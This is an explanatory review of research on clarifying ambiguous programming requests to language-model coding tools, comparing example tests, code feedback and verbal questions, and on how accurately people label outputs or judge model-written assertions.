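Several recent systems resolve disagreements between programs without asking the user. *BACE* (2026) searches for an input on which two programs differ, keeps both outputs as rival tests, and decides between them using statistics on which programs pass which tests. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes another method that selects programs by comparing their behaviour. When a request has two reasonable readings, these methods can find the one the model favours, which may not be the one the user intended.

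### Later systems that ask

Unlike TiCoder, the method in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) has the model write new programs after each answer. It samples five possible questions, picks the one with the highest information gain, and turns the answer into a test. The system adds this test to the requirements it gives the model and keeps only the new programs that pass every test so far. The new programs can therefore follow an interpretation of the request that none of the first programs did.

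Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, compared TiCoder with their newer system on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their system translates the code into structured English, highlights lines that may not match the request, and asks the user about them. When a language model played the user, the system raised accuracy from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. It beat TiCoder with both models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use many software libraries.

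TiCoder had five programs and five tests per task in this comparison, down from 100 programs and 50 tests in the original experiments, so it was less likely to have a correct program or a useful test. The new system could also take up much more of the user's time than TiCoder did. It asked an average of 8.8 questions per task on BigCodeBench with GPT-5.4, and 86 on a benchmark of trading strategies from finance papers.

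Yuan and colleagues also studied about 200 failures each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 148 harder BigCodeBench tasks. They judged that a user could recognise over 80% of these failures from a plain description of what the code did. Of those, 44% to 47% came from something the request left open. In some, the model filtered out records that the user expected to keep, or returned a default value where the user expected an error.

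A test can expose a mistake like this only if its input includes such a record or triggers the error. The model has to think of that case when it writes the tests, but it may not have noticed that the request was unclear about it. Yuan and colleagues add that in data analysis the output is often a statistic computed from a large data set, and few users could tell from a single figure whether the calculation was right.

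### From approved tests to fuller specifications

An approved test settles what the program should do for one input. Lahiri proposed in March 2026 that tools should build on such tests to produce specifications that cover every input, which he calls *intent formalization*. He describes four levels:

| Level | What it states | How a tool uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The correct output for particular inputs | Runs the program on those inputs |
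| Code contracts | Conditions that every result must meet | Checks them whenever the program runs |
| Logical contracts | Conditions in a language designed for proofs | Proves them for all inputs |
| Domain-specific languages | The complete behaviour, in a specialised notation | Generates the program from it |

For the user who wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, a test might check that [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4]. Lahiri's code contract for the same request requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no others. The contract applies to any list the user supplies, and it rules out the more common program, which keeps one copy of each number.

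A model may write a contract that doesn't match what the user wants, and only the user can confirm whether it does. Lahiri suggests using approved tests to check the contract in two ways, neither of which needs a finished program. A contract is *sound* on the tests if it accepts all their correct outputs. Its *completeness* is the share of altered, incorrect outputs that it rejects.

In his example, the contract accepts [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4], so it is sound on that test. It rejects [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input, and [1,3], because 4 is missing. But it accepts [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], since neither condition restricts order or repeats in the result. If the user considers both wrong, the contract has rejected two of the four wrong outputs. The altered outputs that a contract accepts are useful for writing further questions, such as whether the order of the result matters.

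Language models can already write useful contracts. In earlier work that Lahiri cites, conditions they wrote caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects. The 3DGen system turned the written standards for 20 network formats into specifications and generated code from them with a proof of correctness.

Most of this research deals with small, self-contained functions. TiCoder finds ambiguity by sampling many versions of a program, and Lahiri acknowledges that this takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code or tasks that span several functions. Larger software also changes stored data, runs several operations at once and depends on other systems, so a single input and output may not capture what the user cares about. Most programming consists of changing existing code, and a user who asks for a bug fix also wants everything else to keep working but rarely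 mentions any of it in the request.

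## Is it better to show an example, show the program or ask in words?

Each form can settle things that the others can't. An example fixes the program's behaviour on one input, and the system can run it as a check. A sentence can cover a whole class of inputs, or something that no output shows, but the model may misread it. The program itself contains every decision, but this helps only a user who reads code and notices the decision that matters.

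### One ambiguity in three forms

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the name of the youngest person in a list, where each entry holds a name and an age in whole years. The request doesn't mention ties. The table shows what four candidate programs return for two lists:

| Candidate program | Ana 30, Ben 25, Cal 25 | Cal 25, Ben 25, Dan 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First of the youngest in the list | Ben | Cal |
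| Last of the youngest in the list | Cal | Dan |
| Alphabetically first of the youngest | Ben | Ben |
| All of the youngest | Ben, Cal | Cal, Ben, Dan |

Asking the user what the output should be for the second list distinguishes all four programs. If the user types "Ben", the system keeps the alphabetical program and can save the answer as a test. If the user gave the same answer for the first list, two programs would remain. A user who wants the date of birth to break ties can't answer either question properly, because the lists contain no dates.

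The system might ask in words, "If several people share the lowest age, which of them should the function return?" The user can now reply that the date of birth decides, which tells the system that the input needs another field. But a reply of "the first one" could mean the first in the list or the first in the alphabet. If the model picks the wrong meaning, its program will break some ties wrongly, and the system has no expected output to check the program against.

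The system could also show the user this line of Python:

`min(people, key=lambda p: p.age).name`

When several items are equally small, Python's `min` returns the first one, so this program breaks ties by list order. That isn't explicit in the line, so a reader who hasn't thought about ties will probably approve it. The alphabetical program is easier to recognise because its key is `(p.age, p.name)`. Translating the code into English helps only if the translation includes how ties are broken. For example, "Return the name of the person with the lowest age" is as ambiguous as the original request.

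### What examples can't rule out

Two programs can produce identical outputs for every input but still differ in speed or readability. A user who cares about these differences has to say so in words or by commenting on the code.

Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) prove a general version of this in *Programming Not Only by Example*. If an operation appears in some program that behaves exactly like the target, no set of examples can rule that operation out, because that program satisfies every example the target satisfies. Such programs are easy to construct, for instance by reversing a list twice or converting a list to a list.

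Their own tool lets the user respond to the code. It builds programs as chains of operations in Scala, a language common in large-scale data processing, and shows the value that each step produces. The user can forbid or require a sequence of steps, or choose the steps that the program must start with.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. The user gives a long string in which the answer is "bd", and the tool proposes a program that returns the last two letters. A user limited to examples has to invent a string that exposes the mistake, such as "cababc", which should give "ab". The next program returns the second and third letters, so the user needs another string. A later program lists the pairs but returns the pair that comes first in the alphabet. To rule it out, the user needs a string whose most frequent pair comes late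 in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy". A user who can give feedback on the code could instead forbid the step that takes the minimum.

### Developers who could edit the proposal

Peleg and colleagues tested this with 32 developers, half of them from industry and half of them students. Only eight had used Scala before. One group could give only examples, another could respond only to the code, and the third could do both. The participants worked on up to three tasks, such as counting the non-empty lines in a text. The ranges in this table cover the three tasks, and the counts add them together:

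| | Examples only | Code feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median seconds per round | 71–168 | 50–61 | 54–96 |
| Median rounds per task | 2–4 | 8–15 | 7.5–8 |
| Sessions that ended with a correct program | 28 of 33 | 18 of 27 | 24 of 32 |
| Correct programs identical to the target | 10 | 13 | 17 |

Code feedback made each round quicker but required more rounds, and total time didn't differ significantly between the groups. The examples group most often ended with a program that behaved correctly, but many of those programs contained useless steps that participants had no way to remove. One complained that the tool "insists on using take (5) no matter what I do". Each sequence that other participants had chosen to forbid kept reappearing for an average of 22% of the examples group.

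Participants who could give both examples and code feedback chose code feedback about two-thirds of the time. They were also correct more often than those who could give only code feedback, although the groups were small enough that this could be chance. The tool displayed the program's intermediate values for every example the user had given, so participants who couldn't add examples saw those values only for the initial one. Peleg and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, because it left those participants with less evidence for judging whether the program was right.

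The study doesn't show that code feedback is quicker than answering output questions, because participants in the examples group had to invent the inputs themselves. A system that searches for distinguishing inputs does this for the user. With good examples, the tool had to show fewer programs. When one of the researchers, who knew the target programs, worked through 14 tasks, it had to show an average of 3.0 programs per task with examples, 5.5 with code feedback and 3.9 with both.

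### Browsing programs or answering questions about examples

In an earlier study, *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), the system found the examples. Mayer, Soares and colleagues built FlashProg, which extracts tables from text files. The user highlights a few items, such as the authors in a bibliography, and FlashProg learns a program that highlights the rest. If the result is wrong, the user can highlight more items by hand, and the researchers added two other ways to correct it.

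The first is a program viewer, which describes the program in English. Clicking on part of the description opens a list of up to five alternatives for that part, and hovering over one previews its effect on the file. For example, if a rule ends each author list at a certain word on the second line, the user might replace it with one that ends the list at a full stop.

The second was a series of questions. FlashProg makes variants of its top-ranked program by swapping in alternative parts. It runs them on the user's file, finds the first place where the results differ, and asks which passage to highlight. In the bibliography, it might offer "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or neither. Each choice becomes a new example, and FlashProg learns the program again. In the study, no column of the table took more than five rounds of questions.

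Twenty-nine people completed the study, 25 men and four women aged 19 to 34. Their programming experience ranged from none to nearly 20 years. Each participant extracted data from three files: a list of bank addresses, a page of search results for chairs, and a log from a bioinformatics experiment. They used only highlighting for one file, highlighting and the program viewer for another, and highlighting and the questions for the third. The researchers rotated the order so that some participants used each interface with each file. To count errors, they checked 31 values across the files, chosen in advance at places that needed attention.

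| | Program viewer | Questions about examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than with highlighting alone | p = 0.06 | p = 0.01 |
| More confidence in the result | no significant difference | p = 0.07 |
| Participants who used it | 13 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Average usefulness rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interface had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the drop in errors with the questions is significant, although Mayer and colleagues treat all three results as positive. Error counts didn't differ significantly between the two added interfaces, and neither interface changed how long people took. Fifteen participants rated the questions more useful than the viewer, and four rated the viewer higher. Neither interface made people more willing to trust the program on other files.

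Participants made fewer errors when they had the program viewer, but reading programs may have had little to do with it. Fewer than half the participants used the viewer, and only four of the 13 who used it reported trying the lists of alternatives. One experienced programmer understood the program but couldn't see how to change it. The researchers suspect that people who had the viewer looked at the screen for longer and so noticed more mistakes. Programming experience had no measurable effect on the number of errors.

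The study also changed both the format and how much help users got in finding mistakes. The questions took users straight to a doubtful passage, while the viewer left them to notice a mistake and work out which part of the program caused it. Mayer and colleagues think this is why people preferred the questions. A viewer that pointed to the doubtful part of the program might have done better.

Two years later, Le and colleagues gave two reasons why reading the program doesn't reassure people, even those who can program. The code these tools produce is hard to read. One Microsoft-certified expert wrote of a data-extraction program, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Users are also unsure what they want in cases they haven't seen yet. Clearer code would help only with the first problem, since a user can understand exactly what the program does with ties without having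 decided what it should do.

These results are compatible with Peleg's developers preferring code feedback. Peleg's programs were short chains of named operations with the value after each step, whereas FlashProg's were rules for matching patterns in text. The alternatives to code feedback also differed, since FlashProg's users only had to pick one of two passages on the screen, which is much easier than inventing a string like "xyzzzy". Code feedback therefore seems most useful to programmers when the code is short and readable, especially if the system can't find a good example for them.

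### Turning a disagreement into a question

With language models, a system can find a disagreement by running programs and then ask about it in words. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, designed an early system of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes some test inputs, and the system makes many more by mutating them.
2. The model writes several programs for the request, and the system runs them on the inputs.
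3. If all the outputs match, the system returns one of the programs without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model works out what in the request could have led to the difference and writes clarifying questions.
5. The system adds the questions and the user's replies to the request, and the model writes the final program.

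For the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asked questions about every request, asked five, including one about the programming language, although the request already contained a line of Python.

Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 on 427 short Python tasks from MBPP. The programs disagreed on 140 of them, and ClarifyGPT asked an average of 2.85 questions about each of those. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions, three people per task. The share of tasks solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. When GPT-4 answered the questions instead, with access to the correct tests, the share was 78.7%.

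The ten participants had also seen the tests, so that they would know what each task was meant to do. They could look up whether the sort was ascending. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could use correct answers, but not whether users would know the answers themselves.

The gains also depended on showing the model worked examples of how to ask and answer such questions. With three examples in each prompt, ClarifyGPT raised GPT-4's average over four benchmarks from 68.0% to 75.8%. Without examples, the average was 68.6%. Three worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, without clarification, gave 69.8%, so having examples in the prompt doesn't by itself explain most of the gain.

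The models in these tests are long out of date, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, have since run ClarifyGPT with four newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About five in six of its questions either matched nothing on the benchmark's list of points that needed clarifying or repeated a point it had already covered. The researchers note that programs can produce different outputs because one of them has a bug, even when the request is clear. ClarifyGPT treats the difference as a sign that the request is ambiguous and asks the user about it.

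Comparing outputs also limits which programs ClarifyGPT can handle. Mu and colleagues say it doesn't suit programs that take images or files as input, and may work poorly on code that returns no value, such as a script that trains a neural network.

### Why models ask weak questions

ClarifyGPT shows the model some conflicting programs but doesn't measure how well a question would separate them. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* scores each possible question by its information gain. The system can run the sampled programs to get their answers to a question about a test, but the model has to work out how each sampled solution would answer a question in words.

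The paper tests verbal questions with a guessing game in which the model has ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. Before asking each question, the model lists 20 varied animals that fit the answers so far and writes five candidate questions. It answers each candidate question for every animal on the list, and the system asks the one that splits the list most evenly.

The table shows how highly the model ranked the correct animal among ten guesses at the end of the game. A score of 10 means that it came first, and 0 means that it wasn't on the list:

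| How the question was chosen | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes one question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Model writes five and picks one | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Highest information gain, all animals weighted equally | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Highest information gain, weighted by the model's probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

To write a good question directly, a model has to work out which solutions are still possible and find a feature that divides them, without listing them. The researchers think models are better at producing solutions than at this kind of reasoning. If a model lists the possible solutions first, it can choose a question by counting how many of them have each feature. The researchers also suggest, but didn't test, that models have seen few clarifying questions in their training data.

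Weighting the animals by the model's probabilities made the questions worse. The model gave some animals higher probability for reasons unrelated to the one it had to guess, and its questions concentrated on those animals. Chan and Cotterell's finding that models put too much probability on their top-ranked program is consistent with this. A system with an unreliable prior may do better to ignore it when choosing questions.

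GPT-4o-mini did almost as well when it picked from its own five questions as when the system counted for it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may need less help. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) applies similar ideas to a version of Twenty Questions. That game is easier than clarifying a program because the player who answers already knows the animal, whereas a user may never have thought about ties.

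In its coding experiments, *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* compares two forms of example, with a reference program giving the answers. This table shows how many of the model's programs passed the hidden tests after four questions:

| Model and benchmark | Pass/fail, model's own question | Pass/fail, highest gain | Output, model's own question | Output, highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
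| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on competition problems from the APPS dataset, using only those that came without examples. Choosing a better pass/fail question helped as much as switching to output questions, and doing both helped about twice as much as either change alone. Output questions would take a person more work, though. None of the coding experiments used questions in words.

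### Few direct comparisons

Hardly any experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare verbal questions with examples on the same programming tasks while keeping everything else the same. Yuan and colleagues compared TiCoder's tests with questions about an English version of the code, but their system also asked many more questions. Barnaby and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions about imaginary scenarios with labelling real inputs, so the inputs differed as well as the question format.

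The closest comparison is *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), in which people spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions about which email addresses a website should accept. People disagree about this, for instance over an address's length or special characters. Some participants judged invented addresses, some answered yes-or-no questions about rules, and some answered open questions. Others instead wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted how each participant would judge a new set of addresses.

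The experiment also covered article recommendations and a moral question, with 388 participants in all. Across these subjects, answering GPT-4's questions often led to better predictions than writing a paragraph. Participants reported that answering took no more effort and that the questions raised points they hadn't considered.

This experiment supports asking questions in general more than it supports any one form of question. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants in each subject area. Participants could also explain as much as they liked, so a person judging an invented address might state a general rule as well. GPT-4 predicted judgments instead of writing a program, so the experiment didn't test whether a rule given in words could be translated correctly into code.

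### Asking in words and checking by running code

A system can ask in words but use programs to decide which questions are worth asking. Fang and colleagues' system, CONTRA, first has the model write as many clarifying questions as it can, each with two plausible answers. The model then discards questions that don't concern the program's behaviour or that the request already answers. To discard a question as already answered, it must cite the words in the request that answer it.

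CONTRA tests each remaining question by writing programs for both answers. For the youngest-person function, one answer might be "return the first in the list" and the other "return all of them". The model writes three programs for each answer and at least seven inputs that are valid under both. CONTRA runs all six programs on every input. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, at least two programs from the first group agree on one output and at least two from the second group agree on a different one. Requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely that a single bug will produce an unnecessary question, as it can in ClarifyGPT.

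After each reply, the model looks through the remaining questions again and either picks another or stops. For example, if the user has said that the date of birth decides, the model may no longer need to ask about alphabetical order.

Fang and colleagues compared the methods on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per request. The figures are averages over four models:

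| Method | Questions that were needed | Needed questions that it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume, which adds a second agent to review the decision | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed more than three-fifths of the needed questions. These figures depend on the benchmark's list, so a sensible question that isn't on it counts as unnecessary. They also measure only the questions, not the code the model wrote afterwards.

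Running the programs can also filter out useful questions. With GPT-5-mini, leaving out that step lowered the share of CONTRA's questions that were needed from 36.2% to 28.0%, but raised the share of needed questions that it asked from 34.6% to 38.9%. The check can drop a good question if none of the inputs reveals the difference, such as a question about ties when no list contains one. It also drops any question whose answer doesn't affect the output, such as whether speed matters on long lists. A system designed to ask about speed or readability needs another way to choose which of those questions to keep.

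CONTRA shows the user only the wording of a question, so a reply such as "the first one" is still just as easy to misread. A system could catch this by writing a program for each possible meaning of the reply and looking for an input on which the programs give different results. It might then ask, "If Cal, Ben and Dan are all 25, should the result be Cal?" A yes would rule out alphabetical order and give the user a test to keep, but the user would have to answer one more question.

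## How often do people label examples correctly?

In most experiments that measured labeling accuracy, people got between 10% and 40% of the answers wrong. They do better when the input is small and the output is easy to work out. They are also usually better at confirming a correct proposal than at rejecting a wrong one. There are few experiments, and some measured something slightly different. The FlashProg researchers, for example, counted errors in the finished tables rather than in people's answers to the questions.

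### Programmers with and without test questions

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people who knew Python, some from industry and some doctoral students. Each person worked on three short tasks from MBPP, with a different assistant for each task. One assistant showed five programs and asked nothing. Before showing programs, the second asked two pass/fail questions, and the third asked for the correct output on the same two inputs. Both then removed the programs that contradicted the answers.

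Four of the five programs were faulty and written by GPT-3.5, and the fifth was correct. Participants who labelled both tests correctly had three or four programs left to compare. They could run the programs but not edit them, and had to say which one, if any, was correct.

| | No questions | Pass/fail questions | Output questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of the code | 40% | 84% | 64% |
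| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The gain in correctness was statistically significant for pass/fail questions but not for the other kind. The differences in time were not significant. Participants reported significantly less mental load with either kind of question.

The percentages in the first row show how often people ended up with the right program, so they depend on reading code as well as on labelling tests. In one task, which was to find the largest product of a run of increasing numbers, everyone labelled both tests correctly, yet two people who had answered output questions still chose a faulty program. Some of the gap between 84% and 64% is therefore not due to labelling. The researchers also selected tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs, an advantage the questions might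 lack in practice.

People whose assistant asked no questions had to find the faults themselves. Three of the four people who failed the task about lowercase words joined by an underscore had used this assistant, and each of the three picked a different program. One didn't run any of the code. The other two wrote their own tests, but none exposed the fault.

Concrete tests also helped people ask what a task meant. One participant who had no tests didn't understand the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" and struggled to explain why until they came up with the list 1, 2, 4, 1 as an example. Participants with tests could refer to a test on the screen.

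### Would people have accepted a wrong answer?

The remaining task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1,2,4,6], the correct output is 0, because 0 isn't in the list. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it. When people had to write the output themselves, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3, the first number skipped within the list.

The people who wrote 3 had the information they needed, because where to start counting was in the description. The proposal may have helped the others because 0 looks odd next to that list, so a reader has reason to recheck the description. A proposal of 3 wouldn't give that reason to someone who was already counting from 1. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might not have caught that mistake, but they didn't test it.

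The underscore task shows that people don't accept every proposed output. Both of its proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them. One, for example, marked "Hello_world" as lowercase words joined by an underscore. When people had to supply the output themselves, four out of five correctly answered false and one answered true. But this mistake is easier to see than the one in the number task, because the capital H is on the screen and the description specifies lowercase letters, while the number that matters in [1,2,4,6] is missing from the list.

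So some people would probably have accepted 3, perhaps as many as the half who came up with it themselves. Only about five people saw each version of a task, so the true share could be very different. If this guess is right, a pass/fail question helps users when the model proposes the correct output and may mislead them when it doesn't. Offering both 0 and 3 would at least show users that the task can be read two ways.

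### Choosing outputs from small databases

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2023) offered people a choice of this kind in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. Their system, APEL, takes a question written in English and finds the database query that answers it. The queries are in SQL, the standard database language, which the people in the study couldn't read.

For each question, OpenAI's Codex wrote up to 4,000 queries. APEL grouped those that returned the same results on 1,000 random databases and kept the 16 largest groups. It gave queries that Codex wrote more often a higher prior probability. APEL then showed the user the question, a small database and up to six different outputs, plus "none of the above". After each choice, it lowered the probability of the queries inconsistent with that choice, but didn't rule them out in case the user was wrong.

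One task is to list the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query finds the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. On most databases this gives the right result. It fails if Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, because it returns "Alice" although neither student has both. Zhong and colleagues point out that even experts find this mistake hard to spot in the query. In a database with just those two students, it's easy to see that the answer shouldn't include Alice.

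### Finding inputs that are both informative and small

The two Alices would expose the same mistake in a database of thousands of students, but nobody would notice them there. APEL therefore searches for the database with the highest information gain among those with at most 30 records. It works as follows:

1. It generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest information gain.
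2. It removes 5% of the records at random. If this lowers the information gain, it tries other removals, up to 20 in all, and keeps the best result.
3. It repeats step 2 many times. Of the databases that are small enough, it keeps the most informative, and it settles ties in favour of the smallest.
4. It goes through the whole process three times, picks the best database and hides any tables and columns that no candidate query mentions.

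This doesn't guarantee the best possible database, and finding a database can take several minutes. Zhong and colleagues therefore prepared the databases in advance, including a separate follow-up for each answer a user might give.

To see what small databases cost in information, they compared them with the sample databases that came with the questions. They used a simulated user who always chose the output of the expert's query:

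| | Average number of records | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | | 72% |
| One question about the sample database | 33,295 | 86% |
| One question about a small database | | 81% |
| Up to three questions about small databases | 10 in total | 91% |

One question about the large database was more informative than one about a small database, but no person could work out an answer from 33,295 records. The system got more information from two or three questions about small databases than from one about the large database.

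Very small databases can also be confusing. Suppose the question is "How old is the youngest person from section A?" If the database contains nobody from that section, the answer is undefined. If it contains one person, the word "youngest" seems pointless. To avoid such cases, APEL adds decoy queries to the candidates during the search. One decoy always returns an empty value, and others leave out part of a real query, such as the step that takes the minimum. A database that separates the real queries from these decoys is likely to contain several people of different ages from section A. APEL also copies names and numbers from the sample database where it can, so that users don't see random strings or a table that places the United States in Asia.

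### How the students did

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students from outside computer science who had never used SQL. The students watched a 12-minute video and earned a bonus if most of their answers were right. They worked on 240 questions from Spider, a widely used collection of English questions with expert-written queries. Usually two or three students saw each Spider question, and each student answered about two multiple-choice questions on it. The databases averaged eight records.

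The students chose the correct output 72% of the time. APEL combined their answers with Codex's probabilities and allowed for the students' mistakes. The next table shows how often the resulting query was correct, using Spider's own difficulty levels:

| Difficulty | Codex alone | Codex with the students' answers | Original experts | Correct query among the 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
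| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students' answers helped most on the medium and hard questions. On the easy ones, Codex was already right more than three-quarters of the time. On the hardest, the correct query was missing from the candidates in almost a third of cases, so no answer could select it. With answers from only one randomly chosen student, 67% of the queries were correct, about eight percentage points lower than when several people's answers were pooled.

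Codex is long obsolete, and a current model would start with much higher accuracy. Labels from people who are wrong more than a quarter of the time would therefore improve its results less.

### The experts' mistakes

The experts' score of 75% is based on a new set of reference answers. Two of the researchers went through all 240 questions with APEL and discussed every disagreement. Where their choice didn't match the output of the expert's query, they corrected the query if they thought their own answer was clearly better. They corrected 61 of the 240 queries, and the lead contact for the Spider data set endorsed the corrections. Since they used APEL to find the errors, they could have missed any that Codex's queries didn't expose.

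Many of the experts' queries looked right and failed only in particular cases. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert's query returns one name even if several people share the lowest age. A query that should list every singer with their number of concerts omits singers who have given none. Another counts countries whose form of government is "Republic" and so misses those listed as "Federal Republic".

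One question had no correct query, because it asks which recording company was founded first and the table gives only the years when orchestras were founded. The expert's query instead returns the company that recorded the oldest orchestra. One student noticed the problem and reported it in the comment box.

### What the students complained about

Some students found the work boring and said they wouldn't want to do it again. Others complained about the arithmetic, since one question required them to add 170,115 and 50,456. Limiting the number of records doesn't prevent this, because averaging eight nine-digit numbers is hard even when the whole table fits on the screen.

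Some questions were also ambiguous. One asked for the number of friends Kyle has, but the database could contain two students called Kyle. Another asked for properties that are "either houses or apartments with more than 1 room", which leaves open whether the houses also need more than one room. Students spent a long time guessing what such questions meant because nobody had told them the wording was ambiguous.

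### Can people spot a wrong test?

APEL's students had several outputs to choose from, while people using TiCoder's pass/fail version see only one and have to notice if it is wrong. Recent research on tests written by language models rarely examines how well people do this. Of the 83 studies reviewed in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), only 11 used human review to decide whether a program had behaved correctly.

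In *CrowdOracles* (2013), Pastore, Mariani and Fraser paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check tests of Java code. A tool had created the tests by running faulty programs and recording the results, so some of the expected results were wrong. One test, for example, passed only if a new, empty stack reported that it wasn't empty. The workers compared each test with the documentation. They could accept the test, correct it, remove the check or say that the documentation didn't determine the correct result.

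When Pastore and colleagues let anyone take the job, workers chose the right option only 38% of the time. They noticed 20% of the wrong tests, fewer than the 25% they would have noticed by choosing at random. The researchers then required workers to pass a short exam with three sample tests. Those who passed were right 90% of the time on tests of a simple, well-documented stack, and 69% of the time on harder tests based on real bugs in two Java libraries.

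The workers who passed often rejected correct results on the harder tests. In one test, a program requests a table with an initial capacity of 174, and the table then reports a capacity of 3. This is correct, because the library uses the number only to estimate a suitable size, but the documentation was misleading and workers expected 174. A vote among 20 workers still gave the wrong verdict on two of the seven hard checks, probably because many workers had misread the documentation in the same way.

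Workers had more trouble noticing that a result was wrong than correcting it. When they did notice, their corrections were right 87% of the time on the simple tests and 95% on the harder ones.

Two other studies asked people to judge general conditions instead of single results. Staats, Hong and colleagues, in *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), gave 30 students in South Korea conditions that a tool had inferred from watching Java programs run. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers conditions that GPT models had written for short functions. About two-thirds of these programmers were professional developers. The table compares the results with those of the workers who passed Pastore and colleagues' exam:

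| Study | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Staats and colleagues, averages for each program and class | 68–91% | 41–74% |
| Pastore and colleagues, simple tests | 92% | 86% |
| Pastore and colleagues, harder tests | 62% | 78% |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 74% | 49% |

Staats and colleagues found no clear sign that people did worse on more complex programs, although they had expected this. In one of the two classes, students recognised only 41% of the wrong conditions for the simplest program, a 35-statement stack, which was a lower share than for either of the two larger programs.

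In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the gap between recognising correct and wrong conditions was biggest for a function that returns the shared elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. Of the programmers who saw the correct condition, 92% recognised that it was right, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong one recognised that it was wrong. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the wrong condition requires the result to be [1,1], although the function correctly returns [1]. The error is easy to miss because the condition checks that each value occurs once in the result, so it appears to deal with repeats.

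The programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, with averages close to 4 out of 5. Experience with Python or with writing such conditions made no measurable difference, and neither did an explanation in English, even an accurate one. People were more confident with an explanation that left out part of the condition than with no explanation, and less accurate than with a complete one.

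### Three causes of wrong answers

People sometimes know what the program should do but get the output wrong because they add up a column incorrectly or overlook a word. APEL's training video for students included a warning about a question on battles with no ships lost in the English Channel, because people often missed the "no" and picked the battles in which ships were lost. Smaller inputs and simpler arithmetic should reduce such mistakes. This may partly explain why the students in Barnaby and colleagues' study did better on Socrates' simple questions than when they labelled ordinary inputs.

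Other mistakes come from cases the person has never considered, such as ties or singers without concerts. A good input helps by showing them the case. The Spider experts, who were writing queries from scratch, had no such inputs to prompt them. But seeing the case is not always enough. Fakhoury and colleagues found that people made more mistakes when they had to supply outputs for edge cases.

In these cases, the researchers had fixed the correct answer in advance, and participants had to work out what someone else wanted. A participant who counted the friends of only one Kyle was marked wrong if the reference query counted the friends of both. A real user could decide which answer they wanted. Real users may therefore make fewer errors of this kind than the figures suggest, though they may also change their minds later.

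People may also agree with a proposal because the system made it. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, programmers took an average of 97 seconds to accept a wrong condition and 123 seconds to reject one, which suggests that many of those who accepted it stopped checking too soon. But the researchers say the difference could also arise because finding a mistake is harder than confirming that there isn't one. Some results are also evidence against a general habit of agreeing. The crowd workers rejected 38% of the correct results in the harder tests. For Kaufman and colleagues' bracket-matching function, only 18% of programmers accepted the correct condition, while 82% rejected the wrong one.

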